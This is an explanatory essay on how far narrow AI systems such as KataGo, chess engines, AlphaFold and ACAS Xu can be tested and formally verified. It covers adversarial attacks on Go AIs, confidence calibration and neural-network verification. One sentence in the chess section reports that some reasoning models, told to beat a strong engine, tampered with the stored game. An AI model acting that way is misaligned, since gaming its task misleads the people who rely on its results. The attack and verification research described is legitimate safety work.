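The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It steered games into positions where KataGo passed too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

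The researchers trained a second adversary against the protected version, and it found a more serious weakness. KataGo would build a large ring-shaped group of stones and fail to defend it until the adversary could capture the whole group. For most of the game, often until one move before the capture, KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. At 4,096 visits a move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

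Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs who play normally, even though KataGo would easily beat those amateurs. Elo ratings can't represent these results because they place every player on a single scale. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's method from its game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

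KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by adding ring-shaped positions to its training. The original adversary stopped working, but training the adversary further restored much of its success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of that defence and two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds of training against ever newer attacks. The other replaced the usual type of Go network with a vision transformer, a different design for processing images.

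| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring-shaped group | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring-shaped group | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attacks | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attacks | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
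| Nine rounds of attacks | Same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring-shaped group | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. Extra search nearly defeated the separately trained attacker, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that the 65% in the first row fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. But every defended program still lost often to some new attack, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring that a person would find no harder to stop than the original. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents with the same blind spot gets little practice against it.

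KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting this weakness. The risk is probably small for someone reviewing their own games with KataGo. The weakness matters much more when somebody has a reason to look for it and a copy of the program to practise on. Both studies concern Go and do not show that chess engines have a comparable flaw.

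A match in July 2026 illustrates the difference between beating KataGo at Go and exploiting it. According to the South Korean report *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, with a head start of two stones. Shin lost the first game badly but won the match 2–1, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). The expert on Wang's team had exploited KataGo to win while giving it a head start of nine stones.

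### General-purpose models at the chessboard

A chatbot can also play chess if someone describes the position and asks for a move. It has no legal-move generator of its own and can answer with any text. *ChessArena* (2025) measured how often the answers were usable, sometimes giving the models a list of legal moves.

| Model and mode | Given legal moves? | Unreadable answers | Illegal moves | Legal moves |
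|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, standard | No | 51.1% | 1.6% | 47.3% |
| o3, blindfold | No | 7.4% | 2.1% | 90.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, standard | No | 16.9% | 8.7% | 74.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, standard | Yes | 2.1% | 0.3% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard | Yes | 31.8% | 0.5% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4.1, blindfold | Yes | 0.7% | 3.7% | 95.6% |

Many of the failures had more to do with following the required format than with chess, and o3's results varied greatly with how the task was presented. Even the best figure in the table is poor for a whole game. If each answer independently had a 97.6% chance of being legal, only about 38% of games would reach 40 moves without an illegal move. Maia-1100, a small chess network that imitates amateur players, ranked first and made no illegal moves.

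*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found far fewer incorrectly written moves from some newer models. GPT-5 gave one in 0.07% of answers with moderate reasoning and 0.67% with minimal reasoning, but the rate for Claude Opus was 14.4%. These figures exclude correctly written moves that broke the rules. More recent models probably make fewer errors of both kinds.

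Strength varies just as widely. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites an estimated Elo rating of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the level of a good club player. In the same study, a model with a language model's architecture, trained specifically on chess, reached an estimated 2630, which is grandmaster level. So the architecture can support strong play, but training it specifically on chess produces another narrow system.

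General-purpose models can also fail in ways unrelated to choosing moves. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) asked models to reject impossible positions, such as a board with two white kings, and in one case Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the violation but scored the position anyway. When told to beat a strong engine, some reasoning models with access to a computer have tampered with the stored game, which a chess engine has no means to do.

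## How AlphaFold reports its own uncertainty

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein and estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is. No calculation can prove that a predicted structure is right, so researchers depend on these estimates until a laboratory measures the real protein. The estimates are accurate on average, but they miss some serious errors.

### From sequence to structure

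A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is fairly easy, but measuring the shape can take months or years. By 2021, laboratories had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes AlphaFold 2, which takes a protein's sequence and predicts the position of every atom except hydrogen.

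The program first searches databases for related sequences, such as versions of the same protein in other species. It lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. Two positions that tend to change together are probably close together in the folded protein, because a change in one often has to compensate for a change in the other. The program can also use the known structure of a similar protein as a template.

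A second table, the pair representation, stores information about every pair of amino acids. For a protein with 300 amino acids, this table has 90,000 entries. A neural network processes both tables in 48 blocks, and in each block it uses each table to update the other. The network also compares amino acids in groups of three, because the distances between them have to be consistent. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms (Å) from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 11 Å apart. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

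The structure module then turns this information into positions. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. The pieces don't have to stay connected as they move, so the module can adjust every part of the protein at once. A final step repairs unrealistic bonds using a physical model of the forces between atoms, but this does not make the structure more accurate by the usual measures.

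AlphaFold 2 feeds its results back into the network and runs it again, a process its developers call recycling. Jumper and colleagues followed two proteins, LmrP and Orf8, through four rounds, or 192 blocks. The network found LmrP's structure early on, but it changed Orf8's structure several times and needed nearly all the blocks.

AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that processes related sequences much less than AlphaFold 2 does and replaces the structure module with a diffusion model. During training, the developers added random noise to the positions of atoms in known structures, and the model learned to recover the original positions. It learned local details, such as the angles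 between bonds, by removing small amounts of noise, and the overall arrangement by removing large amounts.

To predict a structure, AlphaFold 3 starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. Different starting positions can lead to different structures, so the developers usually generated 25 candidates and chose one mainly by its confidence scores. An error in those scores can therefore lead to the choice of a worse structure. For antibodies attached to their targets, the chosen structure kept improving on average as the developers increased the number of random seeds to 1,000.

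### Two confidence scores

The first score, pLDDT, estimates how well the predicted structure around each amino acid would match the experimental structure. It predicts the result of the local distance difference test (LDDT), which *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* defines. The test takes the distances from an amino acid to its neighbours in the experimental structure, usually those within 15 Å. It then calculates the share of those distances that the prediction matches to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four shares.

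Suppose an amino acid has 20 such distances, and the prediction gets 10 right to within 0.5 Å, 14 to within 1 Å, 18 to within 2 Å and all 20 to within 4 Å. The shares are 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, so the LDDT is their average, 77.5 out of 100.

Calculating the LDDT requires the real structure, which the developers had for the proteins in the training data. They used those proteins to train a small additional network to predict the score from AlphaFold's internal representation of each amino acid. For a new protein, this network's output is the pLDDT. Values above 90 count as very high confidence, 70 to 90 as confident, 50 to 70 as low and below 50 as very low. A pLDDT of 90 means that the predicted LDDT is 90, not that the position has a 90% chance of being correct.

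Jumper and colleagues compared predicted scores (pLDDT) with real scores for 10,795 protein chains that were newer than the training data. Chains with an average pLDDT of 80 had real scores averaging about 79. The correlation was 0.76, so real scores still varied considerably among chains with the same pLDDT.

The second score, predicted aligned error (PAE), concerns the relative position of two amino acids. It estimates how far one would be from its true position if someone lined up the predicted and real structures at the other. An invented example shows why a user needs both scores. In it, a protein has two domains (parts that fold independently) joined by a flexible linker.

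| Part | Amino acids | Average pLDDT | Average PAE when aligned on domain 1 | Average PAE when aligned on domain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | 1–130 | 94 | 2 Å | 24 Å |
| Linker | 131–150 | 42 | 15 Å | 16 Å |
| Domain 2 | 151–300 | 92 | 25 Å | 3 Å |

The pLDDT values suggest that the shape of each domain is accurate, and the errors within each domain are small, at 2 and 3 Å. But the position of one domain relative to the other could be wrong by about 25 Å, perhaps the width of a small domain. If the picture shows a groove where the domains meet, a chemist should not design a drug to fit it. A pocket entirely inside domain 1 would be a more reasonable target.

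The pLDDT misses this problem because it only covers distances between nearby amino acids. If domain 2 swung away from domain 1, most amino acids would keep the same neighbours and their scores would hardly change. A high PAE may mean that AlphaFold failed to find the right arrangement, or that there may not be one. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) notes that some human proteins have domains that move freely relative to each other.

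PAE is also useful for complexes of several protein chains. In one complex that Abramson and colleagues examined, AlphaFold 3 gave low PAE to the pairs of chains it had placed together correctly, and its highest PAE to pairs whose contacts were almost entirely wrong. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, convert AlphaFold's scores for contacts between chains into probabilities. Their method, isotonic calibration, uses past predictions to estimate how often structures with a given score meet a chosen standard of quality. A probability of 60% is easier to act on than an unfamiliar score, as long as the new protein resembles those used for the calibration.

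### The CASP blind tests

The best evidence about accuracy comes from the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994. Laboratories give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose structures they expect to publish soon. Entrants submit their predictions before the structures become public, so they cannot train or tune their methods on the answers.

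Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experiments. According to CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction*, nobody may assess a part of the contest that they have entered. Assessors can add new measures, but where possible they also apply the previous round's criteria to make results comparable over time.

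At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 Å across 87 protein domains, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each structure. In a separate test on 3,144 newer protein chains, Jumper and colleagues found a median error of 1.46 Å. That test used whole chains, so it also counted mistakes in how the domains fit together.

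By CASP16 in 2024, predicting the general shape of a single domain was nearly solved. Entrants found the right overall fold for every target, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*. Accuracy for single proteins had barely improved since 2022. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) think most of these predictions already match the experimental results to within experimental uncertainty. Results for other tasks were much weaker.

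| Task in CASP16 | Result |
|---|---|
| Complexes of several proteins | Median score for contacts between proteins of about 0.8 out of 1, using the best entry for each target |
| Antibodies and similar proteins attached to targets | Poor results on three of eight targets, even for an unusually successful team |
| Small molecules attached to proteins | Median error just over 1 Å for AlphaFold 3, with many large errors |
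| RNA | Mostly poor unless a related structure was known |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | High accuracy for a previously unknown shape in one of ten targets |

CASP16 also tested confidence scores. For each target, entrants received about 8,000 candidate structures and had to pick the most accurate. Structures chosen using AlphaFold 2's own confidence scores were typically only 0.02 below the best candidate on LDDT, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. The best independent methods typically chose structures about 0.05 below the best. So AlphaFold's scores are good at ranking its own predictions for the same protein, although the best of 8,000 candidates can still be wrong.

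The CASP17 organisers focused on the weak areas, and the results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and China's National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several tasks, including single proteins and immune complexes. Their system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best of the resulting structures. The rankings only compare entrants with each other, so they don't measure how much closer the field has come to experimental accuracy.

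CASP's independence also depends on its funding. In 2025, Google DeepMind promised a gift to support the contest for about a year, according to a STAT report that boboviz (2025) quoted on a volunteer-computing forum. A sponsor that also competes has an interest in the results, but the hidden answers and separate assessors make it hard for any entrant to gain an unfair advantage.

Other groups have released alternatives to AlphaFold. OpenFold3, an open-source model from October 2025, predicts how proteins interact with small molecules, antibodies and nucleic acids (Voss, 2026, *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design*). *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, May 2026) describes an open atlas of structures predicted by another model, ESMFold2. General-purpose coding agents can now predict structures reasonably well with access to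 databases, but *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found them barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

### When confident predictions are wrong

Published structures are interpretations of experimental data, so a disagreement with one does not prove that AlphaFold is wrong. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) therefore used X-ray data for 102 proteins to calculate maps of where the electrons were, without using the published structures, in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. On average, AlphaFold 2's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the published structures.

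Some predictions had the right local shapes but were slightly bent, or had a domain in the wrong place. When the researchers smoothly distorted each prediction to correct this, the correlation rose to 0.67, which closed about a third of the gap. The rest of the gap came from more local errors. In one protein, AlphaFold 2 gave very high confidence to a stretch of six amino acids that clearly did not fit the map.

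Terwilliger and colleagues also measured how far each amino acid was from its position in the published structure.

| pLDDT | Median error | Share of amino acids off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The score is a useful warning, since errors become larger and more common as confidence falls. But a 10% rate of large errors is high for predictions labelled "very high confidence". In a protein of 300 amino acids, all with scores above 90, an average of about 30 would be off by more than 2 Å. The number for a particular protein could be very different, because a misplaced domain moves many amino acids at once.

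Proteins are flexible, so some disagreement between structures is unavoidable. To estimate how much, the researchers compared pairs of experiments on the same protein in different crystal forms. The median difference was 0.3 Å, and 5% of amino acids differed by more than 2 Å. Even AlphaFold's most confident predictions had about twice this much error.

Side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from the backbone, often matter most for binding a drug. At least 7% of the side chains that AlphaFold predicted with moderate or high confidence clearly contradicted the experimental data. The rate was also 7% among the 733 amino acids that the original papers specifically discussed, so AlphaFold was no more reliable for the parts that interested biologists most.

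### Disordered regions and multiple shapes

Some parts of proteins, called disordered regions, have no fixed shape. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 37% to 50% of the amino acids in human proteins are disordered. AlphaFold 2 usually draws these regions as loose ribbons with low pLDDT. In a standard test, a randomly chosen disordered amino acid had a lower pLDDT than a randomly chosen ordered one about 90% of the time. A low score can therefore indicate disorder, although it can also mean that AlphaFold failed to predict a structure that exists.

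AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts compact structures in regions that are actually disordered, because its diffusion model produces realistic local details even when their positions are uncertain. The developers reduced the problem by adding predictions from an older version of AlphaFold to the training data, so that the new model would learn to show disordered regions as loose loops. The false structures that remain typically have very low confidence scores. People who check the scores can recognize the problem, but someone who sees only the picture may think the structure is real.

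The scores are much less useful for proteins that have several shapes. Cereblon, a protein that some cancer drugs bind to, has an open shape on its own and a closed one when a drug is attached. Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases, including in all ten samples for the protein on its own. Repeating the prediction with different random starts does not reliably reveal a protein's other shapes.

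Neither pLDDT nor PAE can show that a protein has a second shape. pLDDT estimates how well a prediction agrees with an experimental structure, and a closed prediction for cereblon would agree well with experiments on the closed form. High PAE between two domains can indicate that they move, but not where. *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold* adds that AlphaFold sometimes makes proteins look too rigid because most of its training structures came from crystals. The review recommends techniques that measure distances between atoms directly for researchers who need atomic detail.

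AlphaFold 3 also makes errors that break the rules of chemistry. Many molecules come in left- and right-handed versions that are mirror images, and a drug's effect can depend on which version a patient takes. AlphaFold 3's input specifies the correct version, but 4.4% of its predictions in a standard benchmark still had the wrong handedness. These errors remained even though the developers divided a candidate's ranking score by 100 if a small molecule had the wrong handedness or overlapped with the protein. They needed this penalty because the confidence scores did not reliably exclude such candidates.

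Users can check a molecule's handedness with a simple program that compares the output with the input, without knowing the real structure. They have no such check for whether the molecule is in the right place. Most of the small-molecule targets in CASP16 involved well-studied proteins, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate benchmark in which accuracy fell sharply for unfamiliar combinations. The developers found that AlphaFold 3's confidence scores tracked its accuracy for small molecules. CASP did not ask entrants to assess their own accuracy on this task until 2026.

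### From the laboratory to the clinic

The accuracy a prediction needs depends on its use. An error of about 1 Å hardly matters to a biologist comparing distantly related proteins whose structures differ by 2 or 3 Å, but it could mislead a chemist trying to fit a drug into a protein's binding pocket.

Predictions are especially useful in X-ray crystallography. The experiment records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction but loses the phases, which are also needed to reconstruct the structure. Researchers can estimate the phases from a similar structure, and *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases where an AlphaFold prediction worked after every known structure had failed. Researchers then compare the resulting structure with their measurements and correct it, so they can find many of the prediction's errors.

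Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues also used predictions as a source of ideas to test. One example was wolframin, a protein linked to a rare disease that causes diabetes, loss of sight and hearing, and early death. The prediction suggested how part of the protein might fold, with a median pLDDT of 86 for that part. The researchers noted that experiments would have to confirm their hypotheses.

Suppose a doctor finds an unfamiliar mutation in a patient's wolframin gene. If AlphaFold places the affected amino acid in the tightly packed core of the protein, the mutation might stop the protein from folding properly. That is a good reason to study the mutation in cells, but it isn't enough for a diagnosis, because pLDDT estimates how accurately AlphaFold has placed the atoms, not how likely a mutation is to cause disease.

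Drug development has a similar gap between structure and effect. In CASP16, entrants tried to rank small molecules by how strongly they bind to a protein. The best rankings put roughly 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The rankings did not improve when the organisers gave entrants the real structures. Even a perfect structure prediction would therefore not have been enough to identify the molecule that binds most strongly or to show that it was safe.

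To justify using AlphaFold in a diagnosis, researchers would need to test the whole procedure on patients whose condition was already known. They would count how often it missed a harmful mutation or flagged a harmless one, and compare those error rates with those of existing methods. AlphaFold's CASP results don't include these rates, because the contest only compares predicted structures with measured ones.

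## Why a bounded task is easier to verify

How easy an answer is to check depends more on four features of the task than on whether the system is narrow. A route planner and AlphaFold are both narrow, but a short program can confirm the planner's route in a moment, while a laboratory may need months to confirm a protein structure predicted by AlphaFold.

A specification states precisely what counts as a correct output, and a checker is a separate procedure that tests whether an output meets it. If the input range is known, testers know what the system may have to handle. Limiting the set of outputs rules out whole kinds of mistakes, so a chess engine can pick a bad move but has no way to spend anyone's money.

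| | Route planner | Chess engine | AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The route with the lowest total of the stored travel times | A move that keeps the best result available under perfect play | The structure an experiment would find, although some proteins have several |
| Input range | Any two points on the stored map | Any legal position | Any chain of amino acids, plus other molecules in the 2024 version |
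| Outputs | Chains of connected roads | Legal moves | A position for each atom |
| Checker | A short program, for every route | A tablebase, for up to seven pieces and some positions with eight | A laboratory experiment |

The rules of chess determine exactly which moves are best, but in most positions no one can check whether a given move is one of them, so developers evaluate chess programs by counting wins. Researchers can check AlphaFold's predicted protein structures by experiment, but the experiments are so slow that people use AlphaFold largely to avoid them.

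An errand such as "get me to the airport" does not fully meet any of the four conditions. The traveller may want the cheapest trip or the fastest, or may not have decided. An agent may come across any web page while working and take any action its accounts allow. Often only the traveller can judge whether the agent did the job well, and only afterwards.

### Testing against known answers

Even when developers have no checker for a system's new outputs, they can test it on cases whose answers they already know. In their 2026 paper on regulation, Wang and colleagues argue that a fixed task gives such tests three useful properties. A system that predicts which tenants will miss rent payments illustrates their argument.

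A test of a system that scores rental applicants is targeted because it measures how well the system predicts missed payments, which is the task developers trained it to do. The test is properly scoped because evaluators know what an application form contains and what landlords will use the score for. It is reproducible because a second team with the same forms, payment records and measure of accuracy should get the same result.

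A general-purpose model has no comparable target, because it is trained to predict missing words, and a hospital or law firm wants it for other work. Evaluators therefore test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues call the link between these abilities and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous", partly because a different prompt or some fine-tuning can change the results.

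A fixed task makes the three properties possible, but evaluators can still fall short of them. Proper scoping assumes that the system will stay within its intended inputs, but a company might train a tenant-screening system on renters in one city and sell it in another. Even when evaluators know the range of inputs, their tests may not cover it. The attacks that defeated the Go program KataGo used only legal moves on an ordinary board.

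### What a clean test record proves

A system that passes 3,000 tests in a row may still fail on the next input. Statistics can put a limit on how often it is likely to fail. If it fails on a fraction p of inputs, its chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

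(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system passes n independent tests without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, taking natural logarithms of both sides gives −np ≈ −3, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound is about 1 in 1,000. Supporting a rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million clean tests. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a system that failed once in 3,000 tests could have a failure rate of up to about 1 in 630.

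This "rule of three" is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on one such series.

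*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies these methods to self-driving cars, explains that the 95% attached to the bound means that if the true failure rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This differs from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what people had reason to believe before the tests.

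The calculation also depends on how the developer tests. Each kind of input has to appear in testing about as often as it would in real use. The system has to stay the same, so strictly speaking a developer who updates it must start counting again. Testers also have to notice the failures. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 6/n, and for many tasks nobody knows what share they miss.

The tests must also be independent, since 3,000 near-copies of one case reveal little more than a single test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that when assessors have some doubt about independence, their justified confidence in the bound eventually falls as clean tests accumulate. A very long clean record could mean that the software rarely fails or that the tests keep repeating the same cases. A few isolated failures can allow confidence to grow again,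 presumably because they are evidence that the tests differ.

### Proving a property for every input

Testing checks a system only on the inputs that somebody tried. Formal verification aims to prove that the system behaves correctly for every input in a stated region, even if the region contains infinitely many. The standard example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid other aircraft.

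ACAS Xu advises a drone that it is "clear of conflict" or that it should turn left or right, either weakly (1.5 degrees a second) or strongly (3 degrees a second). Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes.

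Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, even no failures in those simulations would only support a failure rate below about 2 in a million, and only for encounters like the simulated ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) instead set out to prove properties of the networks.

Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. The network computes these scores using 300 units arranged in six layers. Each unit adds up weighted numbers from the layer before, then passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. This rule is called a ReLU (rectified linear unit).

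If a verifier knew which units passed on their totals and which output zero, the network would reduce to a set of linear equations, which mathematicians have been able to solve efficiently since the 1940s. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of these two states, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

The Reluplex program avoids trying them all. It searches for a violation, an input in the region for which the network gives the wrong advice. It lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule, then corrects them one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only after it has had to correct the same unit several times. In one case the unit passes its total on, and in the other it outputs zero. Katz and colleagues often found that they needed to split on only about 10% of the units. If the program rules out every case, the property holds for the whole region.

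| Situation | Required behaviour | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft directly ahead (two versions) | Never advise "clear of conflict" | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
| Other aircraft distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Similar to the previous row | "Clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
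| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left | Advise "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | Advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |

The violation in the last row was a real fault, because the network disagreed with the table it was meant to replace. The researchers said retraining would fix it. The 35 violations in the fourth row were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away. The specification was too strict there, and no verifier could have discovered that by itself.

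The Reluplex proofs used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee a sound result. The proofs also cover only the advice. Whether a drone that follows it will miss the other aircraft depends on how both move, which requires a separate analysis.

### From small networks to language models

Many newer verifiers start with the range of each input and calculate a range for every later number in the network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example that shows why this is harder than it sounds. Two inputs, a and b, each lie between −1 and 1. One unit computes a + b, another computes a − b, and the output is their sum, 2a, which lies between −2 and 2.

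A simple verifier treats the two units as independent, even though both depend on the same inputs. It calculates a range of −2 to 2 for each unit and therefore −4 to 4 for the output. If safety required the output to stay at or below 3, this verifier could not prove that the requirement is met, even though it is. Better methods track how the units are related. Another solution is to divide the inputs into smaller regions. If the verifier splits both a and b at zero, the same calculation gives upper limits of 3, 3, 1 and 1 for the four regions, which proves the property. Hard problems can need an enormous number of splits.

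An annual competition measures the progress of these tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that three of the 13 tools in the 2026 round settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with less than two minutes for each. They proved 139 properties and found violations of the other 47. In 2017, Reluplex used more than four days of computing time on the property in the third row of the table alone.

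The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties that the organisers posed for this network. Under these properties, the classifier must keep the same answer when an image changes slightly, in some cases by a single pixel. These proofs do not show that the original answer was right.

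The competition also included vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models. The two networks in the main transformer test had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers had made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers could handle them, and the networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

Verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed violation, and even α,β-CROWN made one such error. The organisers can check a claimed violation by running the network on the input in question. They have no equally simple check for a claimed proof, so they hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that another program can verify. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, came second and had no recorded errors in the main part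 of the competition.

No verifier can yet do the same for a complete language model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied five small models, from GPT-2 to one with about 2 billion parameters. They could verify only one layer at a time, and they checked how closely a simplified copy of part of the layer matched the original. Their version of GPT-2 has fewer parameters than the competition's largest image classifier, so size is not the only obstacle. Transformers also combine their inputs in more complicated ways than ReLU networks do.

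The range of possible inputs also makes a general-purpose model harder to verify. A model that recognises 50,000 different tokens (words or parts of words) can receive about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that nobody can verify a model over so many texts by running it on each one, so a proof needs a set of inputs with a compact description, such as a formal grammar. ACAS Xu's inputs have one, since a range of distances and speeds takes a few numbers to write down, but there is no such description of everything a user might type.

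Researchers can prove some things about a large language model if they narrow the question. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) consider one prompt at a time. Their program explores the model's possible responses, starting with the most probable, and uses a fixed test to label each complete response acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose the acceptable responses it finds have a total probability of 70% and the unacceptable ones 5%, leaving 25% unexplored. The chance of an acceptable response to that prompt must then be between 70% and 95%.

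This works on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Wadhwa and colleagues combined the bounds with random sampling of hostile prompts to test for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language. They counted a prompt as risky if the chance of an acceptable response fell below a chosen threshold. For every task and model, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such prompts were risky. The guarantee depends on how accurately the test labels the responses, and a program that detects toxic language will miss some of it.

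### Operating domains

A proof or test record applies to a specified set of conditions. Engineers call these conditions the operating domain or, for self-driving cars, usually the "operational design domain". It might include certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather. The car also needs a way to detect that it is leaving the domain and a safe response, such as pulling over, because its test results provide little evidence of how it will behave outside.

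Aviation regulators are adopting the same idea for machine learning. They have traditionally approved software by checking that developers built it to meet written requirements. This suits a program that people write line by line but, according to *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), not a system whose behaviour comes from data. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, has therefore developed an approach called learning assurance. Developers must describe how people will use the system, the operational domain of the whole system, and a separate operational design domain for its machine-learning part.

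The written domain determines what data the developers need. For example, the domain of a camera system that helps pilots find a runway might cover three levels of daylight, four kinds of weather and five types of runway. That makes 60 combinations, and the training and test images should include all of them. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 in each combination, the developers would need 3,000 tests without a failure for each, or 180,000 in total. They could reduce the number by excluding snow from the domain, but pilots then couldn't use the system when it snowed.

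EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025) and gave the public three months to comment (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Developers may still struggle to apply EASA's approach. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA for giving only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about how a whole system will operate into requirements for a particular neural network.

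### A narrow task without a checker

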